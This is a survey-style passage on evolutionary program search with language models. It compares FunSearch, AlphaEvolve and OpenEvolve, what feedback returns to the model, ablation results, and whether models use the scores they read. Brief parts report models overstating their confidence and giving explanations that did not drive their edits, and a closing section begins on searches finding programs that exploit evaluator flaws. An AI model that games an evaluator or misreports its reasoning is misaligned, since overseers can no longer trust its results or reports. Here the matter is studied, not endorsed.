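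Xing and colleagues describe a run in which the errors seem to have been lost. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The run used OpenEvolve's prompt but always took the best program so far as the parent. At attempt 46, the model wrote a program that scored 0.264, where 1 would equal AlphaEvolve's result. None of the next 466 attempts beat it. In 465 of them, at least one point was outside the triangle, so the evaluator stopped with an error and gave a score of zero.

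The template includes error messages only from the current program, which had run without errors, so the prompt probably contained none of the 465 messages. The model could therefore repeat the same simple mistake for hundreds of attempts, even though the evaluator reported it each time. The model in that run had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found the flaw in the code without the messages.

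### The three systems compared

Google has published much less about AlphaEvolve's prompts than is available for the other two systems. "Unpublished" marks the gaps.

| What returns | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve (0.4.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier programs | Two, with the better one second | The current program and others; number unpublished | The current program, top programs and diverse programs; the user sets the numbers |
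| Scores | None, only the order | Printed above each program | Printed |
| Several metrics | No | Yes | Yes, and some can define the MAP-Elites grid |
| Program output | No | Optional | If the evaluator returns it as an artifact |
| Error messages | No | As insights in the cloud service; unpublished for the 2025 system | As artifacts |
| Errors from failed programs | No | Unpublished; Google's guidance conflicts | Probably only if the search picks the failed program again |
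| A second model's judgment | No | As scores | As scores or comments |
| Place in the population | No | Unpublished | Feature coordinates |
| Best solution found so far | No | Goes to each new search program in much of the mathematical work; whether the prompt includes it is unpublished | Only if the user arranges it |
| Instructions rewritten by a model during the run | No | Optional | On the project's list of future work |

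## How much of the progress depends on what flows back?

How much it helps to return earlier results to the model depends mostly on the task. It helps a great deal when the results contain something the model could not have known, such as a hidden rule or the reason a program crashed. It helps much less on several well-known mathematical problems, where giving a strong model the same prompt many times often works about as well as an evolutionary system with the same budget.

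Researchers have tested this both by cutting the return path, often with seed-reset sampling, and by changing what it carries.

### The developers' own tests

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of FunSearch on one hard problem, constructing a symmetric admissible set that contains 3,003 vectors when complete. They ran each version five times.

| Version | What the model sees | Runs that found the complete set |
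| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FunSearch | Two earlier programs from one of several islands | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | One earlier program | 1 of 5 |
| One island | Two earlier programs from a single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Only the user's initial prompt | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to settle much. If the full version and the no-evolution version were equally good, and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would fall to the full version 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set found is better evidence, and the full version came out ahead on it. The team judged the skeleton and the evolution of the prompts to be the two most important parts of the system.

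The team also replaced the language model with random edits, such as inserting or deleting an arithmetic operation, and kept the rest of the system. They had tuned these edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind. The runs did better than the team expected, but all of them stalled at least 240 vectors short of the complete set, after more than 50 million programs. Random edits don't respond to feedback, so selecting good programs and building on them can raise scores without a model that learns from its prompt, though on this problem the runs didn't get as far as those with the language model.

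Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve without evolution on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices and improving kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). They ran it three times on each task but published the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how much worse it did than the full system.

AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, but it's unclear how much of the difference comes from its richer feedback, because it also uses stronger models and edits whole files.

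### Editing the best candidate or starting over

A no-evolution test removes both the earlier program that the model would have edited and any information about how that program performed. Yang and Shi varied these separately.

In one of the tasks, the model writes a Python function that converts durations such as "1h 30m" or "PT1H30M" into seconds. The initial program has four lines and handles only a number followed by s, m or h. The evaluator runs each candidate on 24 cases that guide the search, then runs the best candidate on 24 held-out cases at the end. In most of the other tasks, the candidate is an instruction for a second model. For example, one instruction is for sending customer messages to the right one of six queues, and its initial version doesn't name the queues.

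In each round, the model receives the goal, one candidate and some feedback, and writes a new candidate. In reset runs, it always edits the initial candidate. In inheriting runs, it edits the best one so far. Yang and Shi combined these with six kinds of feedback:

- nothing, not even a score
- the first four failures, in a fixed order
- four failures chosen to look different from each other
- four random cases, drawn again each round, whether the candidate passed them or not
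- a summary of all failures, written by a model, that groups them into three to seven patterns
- the same summary with the correct answers included

The table gives average held-out accuracy on the seven main tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model and ten runs per task in each condition.

| Feedback | Reset | Inheriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.515 | Not tested |
| First four failures | 0.633 | 0.946 |
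| Four varied failures | 0.694 | 0.940 |
| Four random cases | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| Summary of all failures | 0.671 | 0.864 |
| Summary with correct answers | 0.789 | 0.928 |

When every round started over, showing the model four failures raised its average accuracy across seven tasks from 0.515 to 0.633. Letting it build on its best candidate raised the average to 0.946. These averages understate the effect on tasks with room to improve, because the model was already near the top on two of the seven without any feedback. On the other five, accuracy rose from 0.341 to 0.506 and then to 0.943.

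A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results. Using a larger model to write the candidates did not make up for starting over. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.1 mini on three tasks, reset runs with four failures averaged 0.394, while inheriting runs averaged 0.922.

The untested cell would have been the closest match to FunSearch, which returns programs without scores or errors. Yang and Shi used the no-feedback result as the baseline for both columns. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how far a model would get by editing its best candidate with no information about what was wrong with it.

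### Why wider feedback helped mainly when nothing was inherited

Reset runs gained a lot from seeing more failures at once, while inheriting runs gained almost nothing by the end. One task shows why. The model has to name a string's type, such as `ipv4` or `hex_color`, using twelve labels that the initial instruction leaves out. Each label has two search cases, and the first four failures cover only two labels, `iso_date` and `us_date`.

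In a reset run, the model sees the same four failures in every round, so it keeps learning the same two labels. A summary of all the failures shows it more labels, and raised accuracy on this task from 0.408 to 0.683. In an inheriting run, once the candidate handles the two date labels, those cases drop off the list of failures and others take their place. The model saw 54% of the search cases on average over a whole inheriting run, compared with 17% in a reset run, and accuracy reached 0.917.

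Inheriting runs therefore benefit in two ways. The candidate keeps the rules the model has already worked out, and the feedback moves on to new errors. Yang and Shi point out that their experiment doesn't fully separate these two effects. Separating them would require reset runs that also show the model every failure an inheriting run has seen so far.

Returning four failures at a time to the model quickly caught up with returning the full summary, which here includes correct answers. The comparison uses accuracy on the search cases, averaged over the five tasks with room to improve.

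| Round | Reset, four failures | Reset, summary | Inheriting, four failures | Inheriting, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.659 | 0.487 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| 7 | 0.587 | 0.767 | 0.971 | 0.956 |

The summary's advantage disappeared by round four in inheriting runs but lasted to the end in reset runs. Even with a summary of every failure, a reset run has to get all the rules right in a single rewrite. Wider feedback might keep its advantage longer on tasks with many more kinds of error than a few rounds can cover at four failures each.

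The content of the feedback also matters. In inheriting runs, random cases did worse than failures because some of the four cases shown were ones the candidate already passed. The summary without correct answers did badly mostly because of one task, writing replies that follow a company's support policies. For that task, 125 of 156 summaries left out the grading criteria. Inheriting runs scored 0.519 with those summaries and 0.981 with four raw failures.

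### When feedback makes the model drop cases

On the duration task, showing the model the first four failures lowered held-out accuracy in reset runs from 0.633 with no feedback to 0.562. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.863.

Without feedback, the model often used its prior knowledge of duration formats to write a general parser. When it was given four similar failures, it tended to write code for those and leave out formats it would otherwise have handled. Yang and Shi measured this by taking the kinds of input that the initial program failed on but the four examples didn't include, and calculating the average share of these that a new program handled completely.

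| Task | No feedback | First four failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Durations | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| File sizes | 43.1% | 31.8% |
| Hidden labels | 13.3% | 15.1% |

The share didn't fall for the hidden labels, probably because the model could seldom guess them anyway. On the duration task, Yang and Shi also tried showing failures in only one format, which gave 0.9%, and showing four random failures each round, which gave 11.8%. These results support their explanation that narrow feedback caused the problem, although the random version's improvement over no feedback could be chance. The effect doesn't always outweigh the benefit of feedback, since held-out accuracy on file sizes still rose slightly, from 0.738 to 0.767.

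The same thing could happen in an evolutionary system whose evaluator stops at the first error and returns only that one. Inheritance reduces the risk, since a new candidate keeps most of what already works in its parent. On the five tasks with room to improve, new candidates in inheriting runs still solved 70% to 95% of the cases their parents had solved.

### Results outside the tasks built for the test

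Yang and Shi built most of their main tasks by leaving rules out of the initial candidate. This favors methods that collect rules over several rounds, so they added two public benchmarks. The average benefit of inheritance was 0.238 on the main tasks and 0.088 on the public benchmarks. Nearly all of the benefit on the public benchmarks came from one of banking queries, where the model has to discover twelve labels. On the other, which covers translation errors, the initial instruction already lists every possible answer, and the benefit was only 0.017.

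The banking task also shows that returning a fact to the model isn't always enough. The correct labels appeared in the feedback, but inheriting runs with four failures ended with an average of only 5.6 of the twelve labels in the instruction and scored 0.372. GEPA, a prompt optimizer whose prompt tells the model to copy facts from the feedback, scored 0.664. When Yang and Shi added a similar one-sentence request to their own prompt, their score rose to 0.856, with an average of 11.7 labels in the final instruction. Reset runs with the same sentence kept receiving the same four labels and scored 0.317. On the translation task, the sentence lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592.

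These runs are much shorter than a typical evolutionary search, and most improve instructions rather than programs. The held-out sets are also small, with 12 to 72 examples.

### Matched budgets in program search

Xing and colleagues compared longer program searches, with up to 512 model calls per run, on geometric problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One version used every call for seed-reset sampling. The others spread the same number of calls over several generations and always built on the best program so far. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

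With 128 calls and a model of 8 billion parameters, building on earlier programs added 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on a problem about spacing 16 points as evenly as possible. With 512 calls, the gain on the spacing problem was still 0.115 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but it had shrunk to 0.016 for the smaller model, whose scores had leveled off. These figures somewhat favor evolution, because Xing and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the calls between generations and parallel samples and reported the best, while seed-reset sampling has only one way to divide them.

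Methods that returned information to the model also did better in a test on programs for mobile networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, evolved programs that divide a network's capacity among several services as signal quality changes. They gave every method 64 proposals per run and ran each ten times with Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolving versions returned the parent program, its score and a summary of how it performed to the model. The table shows average scores on 200 simulated traces that the search hadn't used. A program given perfect information about the current signal scored 1.052.

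| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 64 independent answers to the same prompt | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a simple program that scores −0.016 | 0.529 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.613 |
| Evolution from the expert rule | 0.677 |

Evolution from scratch doubled the score of independent sampling, although the gap between their averages was about as large as the variation between runs. It still fell well short of the expert rule. Starting from a poor program improved the result by even more than the return path did. That program contained a formula linking signal quality to data speed, which the task description left out, so it may have helped by giving the model information it couldn't get elsewhere. Its structure could also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

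This test also can't separate the effects of the parent, the score and the performance summary, because they always went back to the model together.

### Simple baselines on the AlphaEvolve problems

Returning results to the model made much less difference in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). The study tested three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models and spending $20 per problem on each method.

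- Independent sampling sends the same prompt every time and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. Each new prompt adds three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. After ten generations, it starts again.
- ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It chooses programs by score and variety.

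Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five problems where the methods differed, and higher scores are better in all of them. AlphaEvolve's results are included only for reference because its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
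| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle packing | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Points in a triangle | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Across the nine problems, sequential sampling did better than the other simple method on four, worse on two and the same on three. By this rough measure, returning earlier programs to the model helped a little, even when the system picked them at random. Choosing them by score, as ShinkaEvolve does, had no clear added benefit. However, the prompts in sequential sampling included scores, so the model could still favor the better examples. The evidence against ShinkaEvolve is also limited, because Gideoni and colleagues ran it only once per problem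 and it sent some of its requests to cheaper models.

On some problems, all three methods may have reached the best score that the set-up allowed. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, every method found a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Feedback could not have produced that improvement within the original set-up. On the kissing number problem, however, all three methods ended far below AlphaEvolve. A $20 comparison can't show whether what flows back to the model would matter more in a much longer run.

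Hints that developers write after watching earlier runs can matter more than automatic feedback. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve found its best result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that its developers wrote the advice to correct its typical mistakes. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, which fits that explanation.

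### Kaggle competitions and noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues found that error messages were essential in ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The first programs almost never ran, because the data contained quirks that the task descriptions didn't mention. The researchers had to give both simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, a repair step in which the model debugs its program until it works. With that step, sequential sampling did better than independent sampling in seven of the ten competitions. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six of the ten, while independent sampling did so in two.

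But on ten hard optimization tasks with 50 programs per task, independent and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have followed poor early ideas for too long in its step-by-step search, or may have wasted part of a small budget by sometimes editing programs instead of rewriting them. They did not test either explanation.

Noisy scores can also undo the benefit of feedback. In another test, the methods evolved programs that arrange several language model calls to answer math competition questions. Each program's score came from only 90 answers, so luck strongly influenced which one scored highest. The winning programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions. After ten re-evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Under these conditions, a system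 that returns its top scorers will often show the model lucky programs, and the model may copy features that had nothing to do with the score.

### How far can a few runs be trusted?

Most of the comparisons above rest on ten runs or fewer, and some on only one. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by running OpenEvolve and two related systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks with GPT-5 mini, for 200 iterations per run. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs and iterations.

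The ranking of the three systems changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the system that looked worst in a single run was the best after 40 runs.

| System | Expected score, one run | Best of 40 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

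Scores are in thousandths. Most tests on FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have one to five runs, so they could easily give the wrong winner when the differences are small. The best of 40 is also a single number from one set of runs, so it is not a final ranking either.

Oved and colleagues did not remove the return path, and their plots include sampling without evolution only as a reference line. Their results still provide some indirect evidence, because a longer run accumulates more results while a new run starts from nothing. If many short runs beat a few long ones at the same total cost, accumulation isn't adding much.

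With roughly 800 proposals, about a tenth of the full budget, all three systems did best on Cloudcast with five to seven runs of more than 100 iterations each. Accumulating over long runs seems to have helped there. On a task of scheduling requests to language models, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations, while EvoX did best with four runs of 196. The scores on that task hardly differ, though, so the best split between runs and iterations may not mean much. A third task is harder to interpret because some of the top programs exploited a flaw in its evaluator.

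### Telling the model which edit did what

Most of these experiments return whole programs and leave the model to work out which differences between them mattered. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) extends AdaEvolve with a record of earlier edits. After each evaluation, ordinary code compares the new program with its parent and records which functions and constants changed and how each metric moved. The next prompt includes the ten most recent entries. An entry might show that a change to one function improved accuracy by 0.02 and doubled the cost.

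Lin and colleagues evolved programs that search a collection of documents and rank the results, using twelve datasets, three runs per dataset and an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Held-out ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.346 with the record and 0.323 for plain AdaEvolve. The version with the record did better on nine datasets. On ten, it matched AdaEvolve's final search score in fewer iterations, with a median of 31 out of 100.

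On three of the datasets, Lin and colleagues separated the effect of showing more metrics from the effect of linking them to particular edits.

| Version | Score on search data | Score on held-out data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaEvolve | 0.416 | 0.358 |
| With more metrics | 0.448 | 0.382 |
| With more metrics and a record of edits | 0.454 | 0.403 |

The extra metrics improved the score on both the data that the search was optimizing and the held-out data. The record of edits improved the held-out score by about as much again but barely improved the other score. On one of the three datasets, the version without the record did better. With only three runs per dataset, the evidence for the extra metrics is stronger than the evidence for the record.

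On circle packing, which has only one score, the new version reached 2.617 and AdaEvolve reached 2.619. On a signal-processing task with competing goals, the new version averaged 0.698 and AdaEvolve averaged 0.651. Detailed feedback probably helps more when a program has several parts and several measures of success, because a single score can't show which part caused which change.

Showing the model a metric didn't by itself make the search improve that metric. The evaluator reported how many tokens each ranking program used, but the main score ignored token use. The programs evolved with the record used about 72,000 tokens per query, compared with 54,000 for AdaEvolve's. When Lin and colleagues added token use to the score, both systems found programs that used six to seven times fewer tokens.

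### Which returned material matters, and for which tasks?

| Returned material | Tasks where it helped | Tasks where it helped little or did harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best program or instruction so far, with feedback | Tasks with hidden rules; dividing network capacity; geometric problems with small models | Tasks the model can already do; problems where every method reaches the same limit |
| Earlier programs picked at random, with scores | Most of the Kaggle competitions; some mathematical problems | The kissing number; sums and differences of sets |
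| Error messages | Kaggle competitions, where new programs rarely ran | Rarely tested separately |
| Failed cases with correct answers | Tasks whose rules or labels the model can't guess | Duration parsing, when the cases were too narrow and nothing was inherited |
| Separate metrics | Ranking documents, where programs have several interacting parts | Circle packing, which has a single score |
| Hints based on earlier runs | Circle packing with ShinkaEvolve | Circle packing with the two simple methods |

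The evidence that returning code alone helps is much weaker than the evidence for returning code with other information. FunSearch returns only code, and its five-run comparison is the main evidence here that doing so helps. Yang and Shi did not test code alone, and the other matched-budget tests returned scores along with the programs.

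## How can a model whose weights never change improve during a run?

A frozen model writes better programs later in a run because its prompts get better. The system builds each prompt from the database, which fills with higher-scoring programs as the search goes on. Part of the gain requires only that the model can edit the program it receives. Another part may come from the model responding to the results it reads, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how large that part is.

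### The loop in symbols

Write θ for the model's weights and D_t for the database after t proposals. One step of the search is then:

```
x_t     = C(D_t, κ_t)         build a prompt
y_t     ~ p_θ(y | x_t)        generate a program
s_t     = E(y_t)              score the program
D_(t+1) = U(D_t, y_t, s_t)    update the database
```

Here κ_t is the choice of earlier programs to show the model, and p_θ(y | x_t) is the probability that the model returns program y given the prompt x_t. *From Search to Signal* (2026), a paper on evolving heuristics with a language model, uses similar notation for building the prompt.

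The weights θ have no subscript t because they stay the same throughout. The chance that the next proposal is a particular program y is

q_t(y) = Σ_x P(x | D_t) × p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the prompts the system might build. The second factor belongs to the model and never changes. The first changes whenever the database does. To say that the model improves during a run is to say that q_t puts more of its probability on high-scoring programs as t grows.

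In seed-reset sampling q_t never changes, so the thousandth proposal is no better on average than the first. In the mobile-network experiment by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, repeated prompting gained little after the first few draws, while all three evolving versions kept improving with more proposals.

If a user deleted the database halfway through a run, the next proposal would be no better than the first, whereas a new model given the same database would start from the old model's best programs. *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports that existing systems start each run from scratch and keep rediscovering the same improvements and dead ends. The paper's own system carries short written lessons from one run to the next. With these lessons, OpenEvolve needed 32.3% fewer iterations, averaged over five models, to match the best score it had reached without them.

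Even within a run, the database is a limited memory. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for program evolution, points out that these systems record the state of the search only implicitly, through the programs that survive. They don't estimate which lines of descent are productive or which ideas the search has exhausted.

### Why keeping each success matters so much

Suppose a program needs five improvements in a fixed order. Once the earlier ones are in place, each has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a proposal. A search that always starts from the initial program has to get all five in a single proposal. The chance of that is (1/10)^5, so it needs 100,000 proposals on average. A search that keeps each success needs about 10 proposals per improvement, or 50 in total.

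After 50 proposals from the initial program, the search that starts over has almost certainly found a program with one improvement. It has a 39% chance of having found one with two improvements and a 5% chance of having found one with three. By then, the other search has on average just about finished.

The model's ability is the same in both cases. Its chance of finding the next improvement is 1 in 10 at the start and at the end of the run, so the entire difference is due to the program each proposal starts from.

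The figure of 50 assumes that every improvement raises the score, that the system always edits its best program, and that each new program keeps what its parent had. These assumptions are generous, and the table shows what happens when some of them change.

| Assumption | Average number of proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Every proposal starts from the initial program | 100,000 |
| Each success is kept, with at most one improvement per proposal | 50 |
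| As above, but one proposal can make several improvements | 46 |
| Each earlier improvement has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking in a new proposal | 82 |
| Each earlier improvement has a 1 in 2 chance of breaking | 310 |
| The score rises only when all five are present | 100,000 |

Interference slows the search because a proposal must add something without breaking anything else. A worse kind can stop the search altogether. If the highest-scoring version of the first improvement rules out the fourth, a search that always edits its best program will never finish. Independent sampling could still finish, but only after a very long time. Islands reduce the risk of getting stuck.

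The last row describes an evaluator that gives no partial credit, so no intermediate program beats the initial one and the system has nothing to keep. This happened in Yang and Shi's banking task, where the initial instruction names none of the twelve labels. Early edits that only changed the formatting scored zero, so the search went back to the initial instruction. Only three of ten inheriting runs improved in the first round, and two still scored zero after their eight evaluations.

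The rule for storing programs also matters when a useful edit leaves a program's score unchanged. *From Search to Signal* describes a system that stores a program only if its score differs from every score already in the database, so the edited program is discarded. FunSearch would store it with other programs that have the same scores, and a later prompt could still include it.

### Selection, inheritance and adaptation

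Three effects can raise scores during a run, and only the third requires the model to respond to results.

| Effect | What it does | How to remove it in an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Uses scores to decide which programs stay and which become parents | Choose parents at random |
| Inheritance | Carries the parent's code into the next program | Start every proposal from the initial program |
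| Adaptation | Changes what the model proposes in response to scores, errors or other results | Hide or falsify the results but keep the parent |

Reading the parent's code does not count as adaptation here, because the model would need to read that code to edit it even if the evaluator had never run it.

Systems differ in how much they rely on the model to carry code and ideas from one program to the next. When AlphaEvolve's model returns a list of edits, ordinary code applies them to the parent program and keeps every other line. In FunSearch, the model reads earlier versions and writes a whole new function, which keeps their good ideas only if the model repeats them.

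Selection and inheritance can do a lot without adaptation. FunSearch's test with random edits in place of a language model already suggested this. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) is a cleaner example with a language model, although its task is a word game, not program search. The game, Contexto, hides a target word and ranks each guess by how close its meaning is to the target. The model proposes a category and three words, and the system keeps the five best-ranked proposals as parents. The prompt lists words the parent has already tried, but not their ranks.

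The model therefore can't learn from the ranks directly. Even so, on one target word, the search that selected parents by rank found the word in all five runs, with a median of 446 guesses. When Pan and colleagues chose parents at random, the search succeeded in one run of five, with a median of 1,828 guesses. The test is small, but it shows that scores can steer a search through selection alone.

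### Does the model respond to the scores it reads?

Models use some of the facts in the feedback they receive. In Yang and Shi's message-sorting task, the names of the six queues appeared only in the feedback. Accuracy was zero without feedback and reached 50% with four failures in the prompt, because the model copied the queue names into its instructions.

Scores are a harder case because a number shows that something worked but not why. A direct test would keep the parent and example programs, shuffle the scores printed above them, and let the search run to the end. In FunSearch, the test would sometimes put the worse program second. Nobody appears to have published such a test for evolutionary program search. *PINNForge* (2026), which evolves neural-network methods for solving physics equations, includes a version that keeps the parents but hides execution results. That version also removes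 the system's memory of earlier results, so it can't isolate the effect of printed scores.

The closest experiment on shuffled scores is in *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, October 2026). A frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose twelve training settings for a neural network that predicts physical systems. The model had 20 attempts and saw the earlier settings with their scores. Chan and Mora Jimenez then went back to individual decisions in 18 runs, swapped the scores between the earlier attempts, and asked the model for its next proposal again.

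In all 18 runs, shuffling the scores moved the next proposal further from the original than a control that kept every score in place and only rewrote it in scientific notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129. The typical extra change was about as large as switching one setting, such as the type of loss, to a different option. The number of steps the network predicts during training changed in 49.6% of proposals after shuffling and in 14.4% when the model answered the original prompt again.

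So the model was responding to the scores, not just continuing a pattern in the text. But Chan and Mora Jimenez replayed single decisions and never continued the searches, so the experiment doesn't show that responding to the scores led to better results. The model also needed little help at the start, since its typical first proposal, made before it had seen any score, beat about 92% of randomly chosen settings.

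Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran whole searches with shuffled results and found no effect on performance. Their models chose which genes to switch off in a simulated laboratory screen, over five rounds of 128 genes each. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another, it found 51.8 with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Two smaller open models were also insensitive to the shuffling. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes mainly from prior knowledge.

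A year later, *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reported the opposite for newer work on gene screens. Hiding which genes had been hits lowered the performance of every language model tested. The paper also cites a study by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from experimental results. Stronger models may explain the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, hiding results leaves a model to rely on its prior knowledge, while shuffling them, as Gupta and colleagues did, should mislead a model that uses them. Their test showed no such harm, which is fairly strong evidence that their models weren't using the results.

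Two studies closer to programming suggest that some apparent benefits of feedback come from the form of the prompt. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two small models wrote test cases for programming problems in three rounds. Between rounds, the prompt listed which faulty programs each earlier test had caught. A placebo version had the same format and similar totals but scrambled which test had caught which program.

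| Model | Real feedback compared with independent sampling | Placebo compared with independent sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −6.1 points | −6.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.7 points | +3.2 points |

The figures are changes in the percentage of faulty programs caught. Without the placebo for comparison, the second row would seem to show that detailed feedback helps. On a further set of tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for the first model and 0.3 for the second, which Liang and colleagues treat as inconclusive. The placebo still showed the model roughly how well it was doing, so the comparison tests only the value of the details.

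The other study, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), gave small frozen models different kinds of feedback for repairing their own code. No kind of feedback did better than the same number of fresh attempts without feedback.

Richer reports don't always add much either. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model adjusted a predictive model as new laboratory data arrived. A single recommendation did about as well as repeated feedback, and replacing a detailed report with one score barely changed the average result. According to the paper, these results don't rule out a difference.

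These experiments make it likely that a strong current model changes its proposals when the printed scores change. They provide much less evidence about whether the change helps. In program search, the parent's code already contains most of the search's progress, so the scores may add less than they do in a gene screen.

### Can the model's own explanation settle the question?

One could check whether a model's explanation for an edit mentions the results, and Pan and colleagues tested how far such explanations can be trusted. In their word game, the model estimated each proposal's chance of reaching the top 100 ranks and gave a short reason for choosing it. Because the game ranks every guess, they could check nearly 12,000 of these reports.

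| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 guess | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models overstated their chances by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Gemma was the most overconfident in absolute terms, but it was also the best at giving higher confidence to better guesses, so its estimates could help to rank proposals.

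The written reasons had no measurable influence on later proposals. When the system mutated a parent, it normally included the parent's reason in the prompt. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps, replacing the reason with an unrelated one, with filler of the same length, or with nothing. Neither the words proposed nor their ranks changed detectably. Their estimates are consistent with a benefit of at most about 250 ranks, where ranks went up to nearly 80,000. Choosing parents by rank did not make the reports more accurate over time, since accurate reporting was not rewarded.

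These models were small, and a comment in a program may help the next model more than a reason for guessing a word would. Still, an explanation such as "the last change raised the score, so I extended it" is weak evidence that the score caused the edit. Changing the score and looking at the next proposal, as Chan and Mora Jimenez did, is a much better test.

### Why successful runs narrow

The loop that accumulates improvements also reduces variety, because the model tends to write programs similar to those in its prompt. Selection would narrow the population even if the model ignored the scores, because the descendants of a few high-scoring programs gradually replace the rest.

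*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) studied this process across 15 models and eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. For each task, every model started from the same initial population. A run lasted 30 generations, usually with ten candidates per generation, and each prompt included two or three earlier candidates with their scores. With two runs for each model on each task, the study covered about 72,000 candidates.

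A model's ability to solve the task without search explained only about 10% of the variation in final results, while how often a run beat its own previous best explained about 20%. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average score after the first generation, 56.9 on a normalized scale, and finished at 75.3. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model started at 51.0 and finished at 81.6, the highest final score.

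Strong optimizers made small improvements often, and their candidates gathered in a shrinking region around the best solutions. Weaker ones kept jumping to distant parts of the search space and made occasional large gains followed by long periods without progress. Novelty, measured as the distance from a candidate to the nearest earlier one, explained almost none of the variation in final results. Novelty made a new best solution more likely only when the rest of the generation was already fairly concentrated.

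These are mostly correlations, and one of them is partly built in, since a run that often beats its previous best tends to finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a weaker model wrote some of the candidates. As the weaker model's share grew, results fell steadily on a 60-city route and on bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. The weaker model may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that fewer small improvements caused the decline.

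Narrowing therefore seems to be part of how a good run works, at least for a while. However, new bests became rarer in later generations, and a run of about 300 candidates is too short to show how much narrowing harms the search over thousands. Ellenberg and colleagues' longer FunSearch runs did no better than several short ones, suggesting that the harm can be considerable. Both results would fit a design in which each population narrows freely but several populations start in different places, much like islands are meant to work.

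The models in the trajectory study date mostly from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Current models are much stronger and may refine programs more reliably or settle on one approach even sooner.

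## What happens when the evaluator has a flaw?

When an evaluator has a flaw, the search tends to find programs that score highly because of the flaw and not because they do the task. Because the system samples programs by score, these evaluator exploits spread through the database just as real improvements would, and they can crowd out legitimate programs.

### How an exploit spreads

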